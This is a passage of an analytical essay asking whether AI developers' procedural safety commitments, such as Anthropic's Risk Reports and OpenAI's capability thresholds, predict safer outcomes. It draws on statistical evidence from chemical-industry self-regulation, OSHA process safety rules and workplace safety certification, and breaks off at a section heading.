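# Do procedural safety commitments predict safer outcomes from AI developers?

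## Two kinds of safety commitment made by AI developers

AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they will handle severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI research that runs faster than people can supervise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

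These frameworks contain two kinds of commitment. A procedural commitment is a promise to carry out a defined step, such as a review or a report, at a set time or stage of work, regardless of what the model can do. A threshold commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to halt, once a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the capability threshold. Developers judge whether a model has reached that threshold by running evaluations, which are tests designed to draw out everything the model can do.

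A date or a stage of work triggers the duty in a procedural commitment, while a measured capability triggers it in a threshold commitment. The distinction does not depend on how strict the duty is, since a yearly audit can cost a company more than a safeguard it would have built anyway. A procedural commitment binds from the first day and produces dated documents. A threshold commitment can require nothing for years and then bind all at once, when the model is at its most dangerous and probably its most valuable.

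### Sorting the clauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's main procedural commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system cards that report the safety tests of each new model. This schedule is the same however capable the models are. Each Risk Report covers every model in public use on a chosen date, at most 30 days before publication, plus any internal model that poses notably greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than sixty pages to a single threat, misaligned models (ones pursuing goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

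OpenAI's framework sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to count as High is to be able to run whole cyber operations by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to count as Critical is to be able to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

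That last clause now applies to a real model. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The wording may change, though. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Some clauses have both a deadline and a capability condition. For those, it also helps to ask whether the developer could escape the duty by finding that the model is weak.

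| Developer | Promise | What sets it off | Would a finding of low capability cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | No |
| Anthropic | Commission a third-party check that it followed its main procedures | About a year since the last one | No |
| OpenAI | Measure capabilities in the three tracked areas | Each covered deployment | No |
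| Anthropic | Publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days | A finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Obtain outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information | Yes |
| OpenAI | Have safeguards in place before deployment | A High finding | Yes |
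| OpenAI | Halt development until a standard exists | A Critical finding | Yes |

### Why most commitments are mixed

The two kinds of commitment are less separate than they appear in the table. A threshold has no effect until someone measures a model against it, and measuring is a procedure. OpenAI can rate a model High only because it also committed to running tests at each deployment.

Measuring whether a threshold has been met can take a great deal of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case. The company treats it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Progress has doubled in speed when one year brings as much as two ordinary years. If developers ordinarily use 3 times as much computing power each year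 and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the yearly "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubling means a scaleup of about 81 in one year. But Anthropic has to estimate the baseline, which is progress without significant help from AI, and the policy also allows for a doubling that the company only expects.

Well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations,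 still leaned towards "not crossed". On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be true, as Zinner points out, but the finding in the filing is closer to a considered forecast than to a measurement of capability.

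Anthropic had run into this difficulty before, and dealt with it by changing the trigger. Its policy in force in early February 2026 required it to document the risks from misaligned models, and how it was addressing them, if a model crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective assessment than it liked. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is still a capability condition but an easier one to apply.

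Procedural commitments also have a weakness, because a developer can follow a procedure exactly and learn nothing from it if there is no standard for judging the result. Anthropic, for example, could publish a thin Risk Report on schedule. It helps that the policy lists what each report must contain. But in describing what would keep risk low, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

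A goal can also have both a date and a standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that does at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic compared the two sets of findings and marked the goal complete in October 2026. It classes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, but an outsider could say what would have counted as failure, which is not true of many firmer promises.

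OpenAI, by contrast, has proposed a required step before defining the standard for it. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This requirement depends only on the stage of work. OpenAI hopes the documents will amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is still working on the framework that would define them.

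The newest notable commitment is harder to classify. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording. This waiting period is procedural in that it starts when training ends, but it applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a finding of modest capability would cancel it. In practice it should behave like a procedural commitment, because it recurs with each leading model and requires no finding that the model is dangerous. Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short, and Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*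 (The Straits Times, 2026). Both points concern the commitment's strictness and don't affect its classification. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the wait in a set of voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise later.

A few duties do not fit the test. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise therefore depends on competitors' progress as well as the model's capability. Anthropic adopted it in a February 2026 rewrite to replace an unconditional promise, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

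### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve frameworks had appeared by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them clause by clause.

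All twelve policies provide for accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, and for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's). Nine state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and nine specify when or how often evaluations take place. METR counted whether a clause was present, so a firm duty scores the same as a stated intention.

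The count is also out of date. METR worked from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since issued five more versions, all in 2026, and three of them changed the definition of a capability threshold. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI added that year is tied to dates or stages of development, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's documentation before training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also organizes the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

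Lawmakers have turned parts of these promises into legal obligations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but that clause doesn't set any thresholds itself. Writing and publishing the framework are procedural duties. The duty to comply makes the developer's own commitments legally binding, including any about thresholds, so cautious legal departments have a reason to include fewer of them.

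Not every sentence of a voluntary policy gains this legal force. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles the catastrophic-risk definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. To tell whether a promise is legally binding, a reader has to check which document contains it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of what commitments must contain. Companies sign it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories commit to defining measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Without that last requirement, a developer whose models had passed every tier would have no threshold left to trigger further action.

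### Making a promise and keeping it

The question is whether developers that make procedural commitments later have fewer and less serious safety failures than developers that don't, and whether this link is stronger than the one for threshold commitments. A commitment could predict safety without causing it, because careful companies may be more willing to make one.

"Having" a commitment can mean two things. The first is having made the promise in a published text. On this reading, making the promise predicts safety, and one compares developers that have the clause with developers that lack it. If all twelve frameworks in METR's count contain accountability clauses, having one does not distinguish safer developers from more dangerous ones, at least among those that have published a framework. Thresholds vary a little more between frameworks.

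On the second reading, the question is whether keeping a commitment predicts safety. Procedural commitments are much easier to study here, because anyone can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months. By contrast, METR and Anthropic could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed, even with the same private data. Anthropic's yearly third-party check is relevant only to this reading, because the policy limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

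The two readings can also diverge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. GovAI takes a similar view of the 2026 rewrite, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. GovAI may well be right, but this approach lets a developer improve its record of kept promises by promising less.

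## How to test whether a commitment predicts safety

Suppose the developers that make a certain commitment turn out to have fewer incidents than the developers that don't. Careful companies may be the ones that make the commitment, and would have had fewer incidents anyway. That is a selection effect. Or the commitment may have changed what the companies did, which is a treatment effect. Anyone who compares the two groups sees only the sum:

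observed gap = treatment effect + selection effect

The treatment effect is the difference between the incident rate of companies with the commitment and the rate they would have had without it. The selection effect is the difference between that hypothetical rate and the actual rate at companies without the commitment. Researchers have to estimate the hypothetical rate because a company can't both make the commitment and not make it in the same year.

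A commitment's treatment effect and selection effect can have opposite signs. Suppose risky companies have six incidents a year and safe ones have two, and only the risky companies adopt a new audit, which reduces their incidents to four. The audit prevents a third of their incidents, but they still have twice as many as the safe companies. The treatment effect of −2 and the selection effect of +4 add up to an observed gap of +2, so having the audit predicts more incidents even though the audit prevents some.

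Which effect matters depends on the decision. An insurer choosing which developers to cover needs only a reliable prediction. A legislature considering whether to make the commitment compulsory needs to know the treatment effect, because careless companies would then have to make the commitment too. California's SB 53, for instance, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so checking who has published one no longer identifies the careful developers.

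A commitment may also affect some companies more than others. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, strategy+business' summary of a 2008 working paper by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, reports that self-policing can help firms with good compliance records but is unlikely to improve the standing of firms with a history of violations. If the same is true of AI developers, a law requiring all of them to adopt a voluntary commitment would achieve less than the volunteers' results suggest.

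### Accidents under Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code of conduct is old enough, and has enough members, for researchers to try to separate the two effects. The industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched it in 1988, four years after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Its safety duties are mostly procedural. Chief executives sign annual reports on their firms' safety and environmental performance, plants audit themselves, and executives from leading firms press lagging firms to improve at quarterly regional meetings.

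The American Chemistry Council advertises that Responsible Care companies have a worker safety rate five times better than US manufacturing as a whole. But chemical manufacturing has much lower injury rates than other manufacturing, so this comparison mixes the effect of Responsible Care with the effect of being in the chemical industry.

Comparing members with other chemical plants is fairer, and members do worse in that comparison. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) uses records for 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report by law. There were 304 such accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year). Plants belonging to member firms had accidents in 1.59% of plant-years, compared with 1.12% for other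 plants.

That gap alone doesn't show that the code failed. Members tend to be larger firms with larger plants, where more workers could be injured and more chemicals could spill. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found that member plants released on average more than twice as much toxic air pollution as other plants. They also point out that selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Responsible firms may be more eager to join, but the association never expelled a member for breaking the code, so a firm could join for its image and change very little.

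Firms also have a reason to join a self-regulatory body: it can protect them from the effects of other firms' accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up a self-regulatory body. Safe and dangerous firms both gain from that protection.

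### The instrument and its assumption

To separate treatment from selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed an instrument, which is something that made firms more likely to join Responsible Care but had no other connection with accidents. They used the ratio of a firm's hazardous air pollutants to its total toxic releases. US law already required plants to control hazardous air pollutants with the best technology achievable, and Responsible Care members pledge to cut pollution as well as accidents. A firm that had to clean up most of its emissions anyway could therefore join at little extra cost and get good publicity. In the data, firms with a higher ratio were more likely to be members.

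If the ratio has no influence of its own on accidents, then a difference in accidents between otherwise similar high-ratio and low-ratio firms must come from the difference in membership. Everything depends on that "if", and the data can't confirm it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three arguments for it:

- Firms cut hazardous emissions by burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, whereas they prevent accidents with guards, pressure controls and the like.
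- Separate agencies regulate emissions and worker safety, and coordinate poorly.
- Even if cleaner plants did expose workers to fewer toxins, the resulting illnesses take years to appear and would not show up as sudden deaths or hospital admissions.

These arguments are decent but leave some room for doubt. A firm whose emissions are mostly hazardous may run different processes from its neighbour, and a unit that burns off toxic vapour adds hot equipment to the site.

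The pair then used a method called bivariate probit, which fits two equations together. The first predicts whether a plant's owner is a member, using the instrument and controls such as plant size, union status, pollution intensity, and past inspections and fines. The second predicts whether the plant has an accident that year, using membership and the same controls. Each equation has an error term for everything that nobody recorded, and the method estimates the correlation between the two error terms. That correlation was 0.287, meaning that the unrecorded traits that made firms more likely to join were also associated with more accidents.

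After correcting for this, the model gives member plants an accident rate of 1.32% with Responsible Care and 4.31% without it. The difference is 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. (For pollution, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found no comparable benefit.)

The statistical support for that number is fairly weak. In the slides that present the study, the reduction is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if membership had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The usual standard is one in twenty. The coefficient on membership is −0.542 with a standard error of 0.287, which puts it 1.89 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 that the usual standard requires. For fatal accidents alone, the estimated effect is not significant at all.

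### Why the two estimates differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried propensity score matching, which compares member plants with non-member plants whose recorded characteristics made them about as likely to belong to a member firm. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members actually had 1.59, so by this estimate they would have had about 2.25 without the code, a reduction of about 29%.

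Both estimates have to fit the same observed gap of 0.47, so each implies a selection effect of a particular size:

| Accidents per 100 plant-years | Matching | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap, members minus others | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Estimated treatment effect | −0.66 | −2.99 |
| Implied selection effect | +1.13 | +3.46 |

The larger estimate is right only if the firms that joined were far more dangerous than those that stayed out, because the model's 4.31% is nearly four times the rate at non-member plants.

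That could be true, because matching can only correct for what is in the records. Managers know about unrecorded problems at their plants, such as an ageing reactor or a run of near misses. If managers with such worries were more likely to join, matching would understate the code's effect, and the instrumental-variable estimate would include the part that matching missed.

The other possibility is that the method inflated the estimate. Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, tested bivariate probit on artificial data generated from the model itself, so they knew the right answer. Standard software sometimes stopped before it reached the best-fitting solution and returned estimates far from it. They expected more trouble in real studies, which have many more variables. Chiburis, Das and Lokshin (2011), in *A practical comparison of the bivariate probit and linear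 IV estimators*, explain that bivariate probit estimates an average effect over the whole population, while the simpler linear method estimates a local effect for those who join because of the instrument. They recommend testing whether the probit model fits the data.

One result in the slides suggests that the model fit poorly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran ran it again on a subset of 212 accidents, those involving process safety failures or breaches of rules related to the code. The model put the rate of these accidents at member plants without Responsible Care at 6.70%, compared with 4.31% for all accidents. A subset of accidents can't be more frequent than all accidents, so at least one of these hypothetical rates is far from correct.

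Later data make the large estimate even less reliable. Li and colleagues, who mainly studied a later rule requiring outside certification, fitted a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. The instrument no longer predicted who joined. They had also expected it to work in the opposite direction, because firms already paying for emission controls would not want the extra costs of a voluntary programme. Since economists can plausibly argue for an effect in either direction, the instrument is a weak basis for an estimate.

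*The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) splits a smaller sample by period in the appendix to a later version. Membership was associated with more accidents in 1995–2004 and fewer in 2005–2010, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Li and colleagues suggest that Responsible Care may have worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Both explanations are plausible. The evidence makes it reasonable to think the code prevented some accidents before 2001, but the 69% figure is too fragile to apply to another industry.

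### Too few developers

Nobody can repeat even this imperfect study on AI developers, and the main reason is arithmetic. Smith and Morrow's formula for the size of a two-group trial, which *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* reproduces, gives the years of observation that each group needs:

y = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The yearly accident rate is λ₁ without the commitment and λ₂ with it. The strictness of the test determines z₁, which is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, the first bracket squared is 2.80² = 7.84.

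The rate of serious accidents at AI developers is unknown, so this example uses the rate from the chemical study, 304 / 23,780 = 0.0128 a year. A 69% reduction would lower it to 0.0040. The two rates sum to 0.0168 and differ by 0.0088, so the formula gives about 1,700 developer-years in each group. Detecting a 20% reduction, which would still be well worth having, would require about 27,600 developer-years in each group.

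METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The table divides them into two groups of six, which is generous. The last column illustrates a much more common kind of incident, using an invented rate of one per year at each developer without the commitment.

| Reduction to detect | Developer-years per group, chemical accident rate | Calendar years with six developers per group | Calendar years if each developer has one incident a year |
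|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (instrument estimate) | 1,700 | 280 | 4 |
| 29% (matching estimate) | 12,500 | 2,100 | 27 |
| 20% | 27,600 | 4,600 | 59 |

The chemical study had only 7,929 plant-years for members. If the matching estimate is correct, a simple comparison of two groups that size would have had a good chance of missing the effect.

The disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent should also be much rarer than a chemical accident that puts three people in hospital. If they were ten times rarer, the test would need ten times as many years of data.

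Comparing more developers would not solve every problem. Every framework in METR's count that sets capability thresholds also contains accountability clauses, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of the thresholds.

The commitments also change too quickly for researchers to tell which version affected safety. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, beginning in September 2023.

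A researcher could instead compare each developer with itself before and after it made a commitment, which is roughly how Li and colleagues studied certification. They could use non-member plants to estimate what would have happened without certification. AI developers offer no such stable comparison group, because their models become more capable every few months and the danger changes with them. The formula also assumes that accidents are independent of each other, but a bad accident at one AI company can frighten all the others into taking more precautions.

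A good instrumental variable might avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to think of one. SB 53, for example, pushes developers to publish frameworks, but it also requires them to comply with what they publish, and it applies to large frontier developers, whose models can probably do the most damage. The law could therefore affect incidents in several ways other than through the commitment under study.

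### Reporting bias

Studying incidents that happen every year would make the required sample size manageable, but someone has to notice and record them. Organisations that look harder for incidents find more of them, a distortion called reporting bias.

Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year in which a model bypasses a restriction. A's staff review the model's activity logs every week and catch 80% of the incidents, so A records 16. Developer B has 40 such incidents but reviews its logs only after a complaint, catches 25% of them, and records 10. A therefore records 60% more incidents than B, even though it had half as many.

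Now suppose B commits to the same weekly review, which reduces its real incidents from 40 to 30. But B now catches 80% of them, so its official count more than doubles that year, to 24, even though it has become safer.

Many procedural commitments are promises to look for problems or report them, so they directly raise the number of recorded incidents. A threshold commitment, such as a promise to add a safeguard at a certain level of capability, does not necessarily change how often anyone checks the logs. Unless a comparison of recorded incidents corrects for this difference, it will tend to favour threshold commitments.

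Reporting bias can also work the other way, when a safety measure discourages people from reporting incidents. Morantz and Mas studied a large retail chain that began testing workers for drugs after accidents. Injury claims fell significantly in the districts with the new tests, but they found some circumstantial evidence that part of the fall came from workers becoming less willing to report accidents. AI developers could see the same effect if staff expected a reported incident to delay a release or attract a regulator's attention.

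Finger and Gamper-Rabindran largely avoided the problem by counting deaths and hospital admissions, which are hard to hide and which the law requires employers to report. This left them with only 304 accidents to study.

### What researchers can measure instead

A researcher could detect a large difference between developers within a few years by counting lesser incidents. To limit reporting bias, the researcher could count only incidents that outsiders would probably notice anyway, such as the breach of Hugging Face that led OpenAI to rewrite its framework. But fewer small incidents do not necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster, because a weekly review may catch routine mistakes and miss the rare failure that matters most. The chemical study found a significant fall in accidents overall but could not establish a fall in fatal accidents, and even a fatal plant accident is typically far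 less severe than the Bhopal disaster.

A delay or pause is some evidence that a commitment changed a decision, because a company that postpones a release gives up something valuable. It is weaker evidence about risk, since the model may have been harmless or the company may have wanted more time for commercial reasons. A lack of delays is just as ambiguous, because the developer may always have had its safeguards ready in time or may have ignored its own tests.

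What a delay shows depends on whether a schedule or a threshold triggered it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in certain research is scheduled, so counting these waits only confirms that the company follows its rule. A stop triggered by a threshold is more informative, because someone has looked at evidence about a particular model and acted on it, but it will happen less often.

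Whether a company kept its promises is the easiest outcome to check. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework they promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some cases still need judgement. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

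Keeping a promise doesn't show that a developer is safe. A company can publish a document it promised to publish, for example, without making its models any safer. Comparing incidents at the twelve companies with frameworks and the six without wouldn't help much either. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most capable and so can do the most harm. They could well have more serious incidents than the six even if every framework worked, much as Responsible Care members' plants had more accidents than other plants. A better test would be to record which promises each developer keeps now, then check whether that record predicts later incidents among developers with about equally capable models.

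## Safety management systems and accident rates in industry

Industrial plants have had procedural safety duties for decades, long enough for researchers to compare their accident records. The most detailed duties apply to plants that hold dangerous chemicals. Since 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required these plants to practise process safety management, a system of analyses, written procedures, training and audits.

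OSHA issued the rule after a series of disasters. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which introduced it, lists several, including Bhopal and the 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant that killed 24 people. In an earlier review of the chemical industry, OSHA had warned that fixed equipment specifications "tend to freeze technology" and could discourage employers from doing more. The agency therefore told employers how to manage their hazards and left most of the engineering to them.

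### How the system should prevent a release

If the cooling fails in a reactor where two chemicals combine and give off heat, the mixture gets hotter, pressure builds and the vessel may burst. For such a reactor, OSHA's rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employer to first write down the chemistry, the largest amount it intends to keep on site, the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, and what happens outside those limits.

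A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. It must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The team might ask what happens if the cooling water stops, discover that the plant has only one pump, and recommend a second. The employer has to resolve each recommendation promptly, record how it did so, and set a schedule for any work. The analysis improves safety only if this follow-up happens, which in this example means installing the second pump. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

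Written operating procedures cover start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown, and the employer must certify every year that they are current. An operator who sees the temperature climbing should therefore know what to do and have the authority to do it. The procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown, so this procedural rule makes each plant set its own thresholds. Engineers can set these because they can measure temperature and know roughly where the danger begins.

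The mechanical integrity rules cover equipment that wears out. Employers must inspect and test pressure vessels, pipes, relief valves, alarms and pumps, and record the date, the inspector's name, the equipment's serial number and the result. If a part is outside its acceptable limits, they must fix it before using it again, or take other steps to keep the process safe until they can. In the example, an inspector should find the corroded relief valve before the reactor overheats. Other rules require a safety review before a new plant starts up and a review of changes to an existing one.

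The hazard analysis will miss some dangers, and incident investigation is meant to catch those. The employer must also investigate near misses that could have led to a catastrophic release, and must begin each investigation within 48 hours. If the cooling fails for ten minutes and nothing bursts, investigators can find the weak pump before it causes an accident. The employer must also audit its own compliance at least every three years. Audits prevent accidents only indirectly, by revealing that people have stopped doing the other steps.

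### Little direct evidence on the rule

*Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) reports that OSHA forecast that safety management systems would reduce risk by 80% in years six to ten, avoiding 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses a year.

The available records do not show a large benefit. About 15,000 plants report serious accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under a programme closely related to OSHA's, and their reports for 1995 to 1999 contain no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. OSHA had given plants until May 1995 to finish half of their first hazard analyses and until May 1997 to finish the rest, so a large benefit should have begun to appear in those years. In Europe, researchers found no significant fall in major accidents over 10 to 20 years under the EU's equivalent laws.

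These findings don't prove that the rule failed. Plants compiled their five-year histories in 1999 and may have missed more of the older accidents, which would hide an improvement. The EPA data begin three years after OSHA issued its rule, too late to show any early drop. The rule also covered the whole country at once, so there were no similar plants outside it to compare with. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) mentions that injury rates from these accidents fell significantly between the 1999–2000 and 2004–2005 reports.

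Rosenthal and his co-authors think that good management systems prevent accidents, but that many firms, perhaps most, don't have them. In a European review, management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported accidents, but the review covered only plants that had accidents. Investigators might find management failures just as often at plants without accidents if they looked as hard there. Rosenthal and his co-authors also concede that neither the EU nor the EPA defined its requirements in a way that separates effective systems from ineffective ones in advance. Without such a definition, anyone can explain an accident afterwards by calling the system ineffective, so no evidence could count against the theory. Rosenthal's team proposes using the same survey to compare plants that had accidents with plants that didn't.

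Accidents are so rare that ten years without one is very weak evidence that a plant's safety system works. The 15,430 plants in the EPA data reported 1,970 accidents in five years, or 0.0255 per plant per year, which is about one every 40 years at each plant. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance that an average plant goes ten years without one is e^(−0.255), or 77%. For a plant with twice the accident rate, the chance is still 60%.

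This gap in the evidence now matters politically. The strictest tier of the EPA's programme is essentially the same as OSHA's rule. In 2024 the EPA added outside audits and more thorough incident investigations, which it said should make releases less frequent. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to cut back many of these additions, partly because the agency had no specific data showing that its current standards reduce releases. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that a final rule was due later in the year.

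Raw accident counts won't resolve this either. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) cites an analysis in which accidents involving dangerous releases rose by 57% between 2021 and 2025. But OSHA's rule hardly changed in that period, so something else probably caused the increase, such as higher production, ageing equipment or fuller reporting.

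### Certified workplaces

Everyday injuries are common enough to study properly, and here the evidence for management systems is better. Much of it concerns OHSAS 18001, a voluntary international standard for workplace health and safety that later became the basis for ISO 45001. To be certified, a company has to set up certain processes and procedures but doesn't have to achieve any particular injury rate, so certification is close to a purely procedural commitment.

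Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual US workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how each group changed over time. Suppose injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year at certified workplaces and from 12 to 11 at the uncertified ones. The estimated effect would be (7 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −2 injuries a year. This calculation removes the initial gap of two injuries, which is a selection effect.

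Safety certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. The workplaces that sought certification also already had fewer cases than comparable ones. For both reasons, a buyer can reasonably expect a certified supplier to be safer. However, the method can't separate the effect of certification from that of other changes made at the same time. If a new manager introduced both certification and better machine guards in the same year, the estimate would attribute the whole reduction to certification.

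*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) was much smaller and found no overall effect. It followed six Iranian companies from 1999 to 2009, three of which obtained the certificate. At one of the three, the injury rate was more than two-thirds lower after certification, but it had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 injuries per 100 employees between 1999 and 2001, before the company was certified in 2002. The other two certified companies showed no clear change.

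This null result is consistent with the American one. Of the two companies that failed to improve, one averaged about nine injuries a year, with annual counts from 3 to 18, and the other about seven, with counts from 1 to 15. A 20% reduction would have prevented one or two injuries a year at each company, far too few to notice against swings of that size. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments deliberately left injuries unrecorded, especially after certification.

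The Spanish evidence is more awkward. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents but more fatal ones, and only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. Deaths are rare enough for a few accidents to dominate the rate, and these figures compare firms in very different lines of work. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in sectors with more accidents, which is the opposite of the selection effect in the US. Both findings can be true if dangerous industries have more reason to seek certificates but the safer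 workplaces within each industry obtain them. How well a certificate predicts safety depends heavily on whether the comparison is within an industry or across several.

### Randomised inspections

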